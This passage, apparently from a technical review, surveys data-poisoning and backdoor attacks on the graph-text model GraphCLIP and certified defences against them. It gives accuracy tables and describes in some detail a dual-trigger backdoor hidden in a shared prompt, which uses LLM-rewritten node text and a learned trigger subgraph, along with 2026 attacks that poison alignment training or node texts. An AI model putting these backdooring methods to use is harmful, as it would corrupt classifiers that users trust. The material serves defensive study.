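| Papers and method | No poisoning | $T=1$ | $T=2$ | $T=3$ | $T=4$ | $T=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, $k$-NN | 74% | 58% | 37% | 20% | 9% | 0% |
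| Cora, DPA | 75% | 57% | 41% | 26% | 9% | 0% |
| Cora, FCert | 71% | 65% | 50% | 31% | 18% | 0% |
| Cora, LeFCert | 79% | 69% | 63% | 45% | 27% | 0% |
| CiteSeer, $k$-NN | 59% | 49% | 29% | 9% | 3% | 0% |
| CiteSeer, DPA | 65% | 52% | 35% | 16% | 2% | 0% |
| CiteSeer, FCert | 53% | 47% | 34% | 19% | 6% | 0% |
| CiteSeer, LeFCert | 65% | 62% | 57% | 49% | 25% | 0% |

LeFCert beats FCert clearly at $T=3$, by 14 points on Cora and 30 on CiteSeer. Without poisoning, it only matches DPA on CiteSeer.

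Lai and colleagues also tested the collective version, LeFCert-C, which makes the attacker use the same budget against all the test papers. This separate experiment used one support set per collection and 100 test papers per class. At $T=4$, LeFCert-C certified 41% on Cora, compared with 24% for LeFCert and 17% for FCert. On CiteSeer, the figures were 31%, 15% and 7%. These gains are larger than on images, where LeFCert had left fewer predictions uncertified. The assumption that test inputs stay unaltered is also more doubtful for graphs, because the 500 test papers make up nearly a fifth of Cora and one edited hub may lie in many of their subgraphs.

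All these figures are well below those for images, where LeFCert certified 84% to 96% at $T=3$. GraphCLIP makes more mistakes even without poisoning, but that explains only part of the gap. Going from no poisoning to $T=3$, LeFCert loses 43% of its correct predictions on Cora and 25% on CiteSeer, compared with 2% to 13% on the three image collections. The correct class must therefore often win by a small margin. This is plausible for research papers, whose topics overlap. A paper on neural networks for reinforcement learning could belong to either of two Cora classes, and CiteSeer has separate classes for machine learning and artificial intelligence. Papers also cite work from other fields, which mixes the classes further when GraphCLIP averages over a subgraph.

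Lai and colleagues also give the class names much less weight for graphs, setting $\lambda$ to 0.7 rather than the 25 they use for images. At the same distances, the names would contribute about 3% as much as they do for images. LeFCert's lead over FCert on CiteSeer suggests that the names still help there, so GraphCLIP's distances to different class names may differ more than CLIP's do.

As with the images, Lai and colleagues' tables leave out zero-shot classification. We can estimate its accuracy from what Zhu and colleagues measured with all the classes, which was 67.3% on Cora and 63.1% on CiteSeer. A 5-way task on Cora leaves out two of the seven classes. If only one wrong class ranked above the right one in each mistake, this would remove a third of the mistakes and raise accuracy to 78%. If several wrong classes usually ranked above the right one, accuracy would stay close to 67%.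 The same reasoning gives 63% to 71% on CiteSeer.

LeFCert's certified accuracy is 69% on Cora and 62% on CiteSeer at $T=1$, and 63% and 57% at $T=2$. Classifying by name alone would therefore probably do better from $T=2$ onwards, as long as the attacker can't reach the test papers' neighbourhoods. This estimate is rough, partly because Lai and colleagues' graph encoder has narrower layers than Zhu and colleagues' main model and may be less accurate.

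### A backdoor in a downloaded prompt

Xue, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Stealthy Dual-Trigger Backdoors*, consider a user who downloads GraphCLIP from a trustworthy source but takes a ready-made prompt from a sharing platform, where the attacker has published it. The attacker knows GraphCLIP's weights, but can't change them, and knows the texts of the nodes that the user will classify. The attacker also chooses the labelled examples and controls the whole tuning process. This attacker has far more control than someone who poisons a few support papers, and their control resembles that of the malicious prompt-learning service in BadCLIP.

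To activate the backdoor, the attacker first has a large language model rewrite the target node's text, with instructions to keep the meaning but make the text look as if it belongs to the attacker's chosen class. The attacker then links the node to a small group of other nodes, whose texts come from the existing graph because invented texts might look out of place. A small neural network learns which nodes to use and how to link them to one another, and only one link connects the group to the target.

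The attacker tunes the prompt and this network in turn, training the prompt to give clean nodes their correct labels and triggered nodes the chosen label, and the network to find groups that make the second task easier. An extra loss term pushes the embeddings of clean and triggered nodes apart, because the prompt has so few adjustable numbers that it would otherwise distinguish them poorly.

The table compares this attack with GTA, an older graph backdoor that Xue and colleagues restricted to changes in the links. Each pair of figures gives accuracy on clean nodes, followed by the share of triggered nodes that receive the attacker's label.

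| Papers, examples per class | Clean prompt, accuracy | GTA, 3 nodes | Dual trigger, 3 nodes | Dual trigger, 1 node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, 5 | 70.7% | 56.8% / 71.0% | 68.9% / 94.4% | 68.8% / 84.4% |
| Cora, 10 | 70.8% | 36.0% / 72.9% | 70.3% / 95.2% | 70.5% / 88.4% |
| CiteSeer, 5 | 71.8% | 49.1% / 60.0% | 69.7% / 93.9% | 69.4% / 79.1% |

The dual trigger lowers clean accuracy by at most about two points, so the user would have no reason to suspect the prompt. With a single trigger node, the change to the graph can be as small as one new link between two existing nodes.

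Most of the attack's effect comes from the links in the trigger, and removing them weakened the attack more than removing any other component. Altering the text raised the success rate by only 1.7 points on Cora and 3.4 on CiteSeer, even with the best of four rewriting instructions, although it also improved clean accuracy on Cora by almost four points.

The rewriting also sometimes changes a text's meaning more than the attacker intends. In one of Xue and colleagues' examples, the abstract of a paper on aligning sequences gains a sentence about case-based reasoning, the attacker's chosen class. The automatic similarity score is still high, but an author reading the new abstract would notice a claim that the paper doesn't make.

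Removing links between nodes with dissimilar texts didn't stop the attack. On Cora the success rate rose slightly, from 92.9% to 94.5%, while clean accuracy dropped from 68.0% to 59.9%. Tuning the downloaded prompt further on ten clean examples per class reduced the success rate to 55.7%. However, after the same further tuning, a version of the attack that adds random noise to the prompt while the attacker tunes it still succeeded 72.8% of the time on Cora and 89.5% on CiteSeer.

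A user who has ten clean examples per class could tune a new prompt. On Cora, this gives 70.8% accuracy, about three points less than continuing to tune the backdoored prompt, and it prevents this attack. Users with no examples don't have that option. A backdoored prompt that Xue and colleagues tuned on Cora still had an attack success rate of 89.0% on CiteSeer papers, so the attacker doesn't need data from the user's graph.

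### Attacks from 2026

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trojaning the Alignment*, attack the training that aligns graphs with texts, rather than the support set. Their attacker poisons a public graph without changing labels, and also supplies the text encoder. They argue that both are necessary, because training pulls a poisoned subgraph with clean text back towards the right class, while changing only the text doesn't move the subgraph's embedding. When they adapted older attacks that change only the graph or only the text, the success rates on GraphCLIP and two similar models were between 1.7% and 42.7%. Some of these attacks also ruined the model's accuracy on clean data, and one graph-only attack cut GraphCLIP's on Cora from 67.3% to 13.8%. Their own attack, STAG, coordinates the changes to graph and text, and they report that it is effective and hard to notice.

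The attack by Luo and colleagues needs less access because it edits only the texts of some training nodes, either replacing them or adding a short phrase, and leaves the links unchanged. They report very high success rates on three datasets, including when the victim uses a different graph model from the one the attacker used to prepare the texts. This attack is the most similar of these to poisoning a support set. It is not yet known whether it works when the user has only 50 labelled nodes and a frozen encoder, and image backdoors that work with large training sets often fail under those conditions.

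### Certificates that count links

*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds on DPA's vote among separately trained classifiers. The method divides the links, the labels or both into $k$ groups, so that adding or removing one link, or changing one label, affects only one classifier. The vote then gives the same kind of guarantee as in DPA, but stated directly as a number of changed links and labels. The guarantee also covers changes to the links around the test node, because each classifier uses only its own share of those links.

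Dividing the data is difficult with graphs because they have too few labels and links. Gosch and colleagues used 40% of the nodes in Cora-ML, a dataset related to Cora, as labelled training data. Dividing the labels into 281 groups left an average of four per group, fewer than the seven classes. With 80 groups, accuracy was already close to 40%, compared with about 79% for a single model trained on undivided data. When the links were divided into more than 50 groups, hardly any node in a group was still connected to another.

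The new method, ST-GPA, fills the gaps by generating extra labels and links within each group. It spreads the known labels to neighbouring nodes, trains a model on the result and adds that model's most confident predictions as further labels. A link-prediction step supplies the extra links. Each group's additions are based only on its own labels or links, so a poisoned group still can't affect the others. Gosch and colleagues report that this considerably improves the guarantees while keeping accuracy competitive.

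The guarantee assumes that the attacker doesn't alter any node's text, because the method uses the texts to assign links and labels to groups. It therefore covers what LeFCert's count leaves out but not the edits that Luo and colleagues consider easiest. The method also starts from over a thousand labels, whereas a 5-way 10-shot task has 50. GraphCLIP might help, since it can classify without any labels. A user could run it on each group of links separately and take a vote over the results, but no one seems to have tried this, and GraphCLIP would have to work on subgraphs that have lost most of their links.

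The simplest protection against edits to neighbouring nodes is to ignore the neighbours. Gosch and colleagues note that a model that doesn't use links is automatically robust to changes in them. In Zhu and colleagues' zero-shot tests, LLaMA3.1-70B, a language model given only the text of the paper it was classifying, got 65.7% of Cora papers and 62.8% of CiteSeer papers right. GraphCLIP did 1.6 and 0.3 percentage points better. On these two collections, a user would therefore lose very little accuracy by leaving the graph out, and an attacker would have to alter the test paper itself. The loss would be larger on WikiCS, a network of Wikipedia articles, where GraphCLIP did seven points better.
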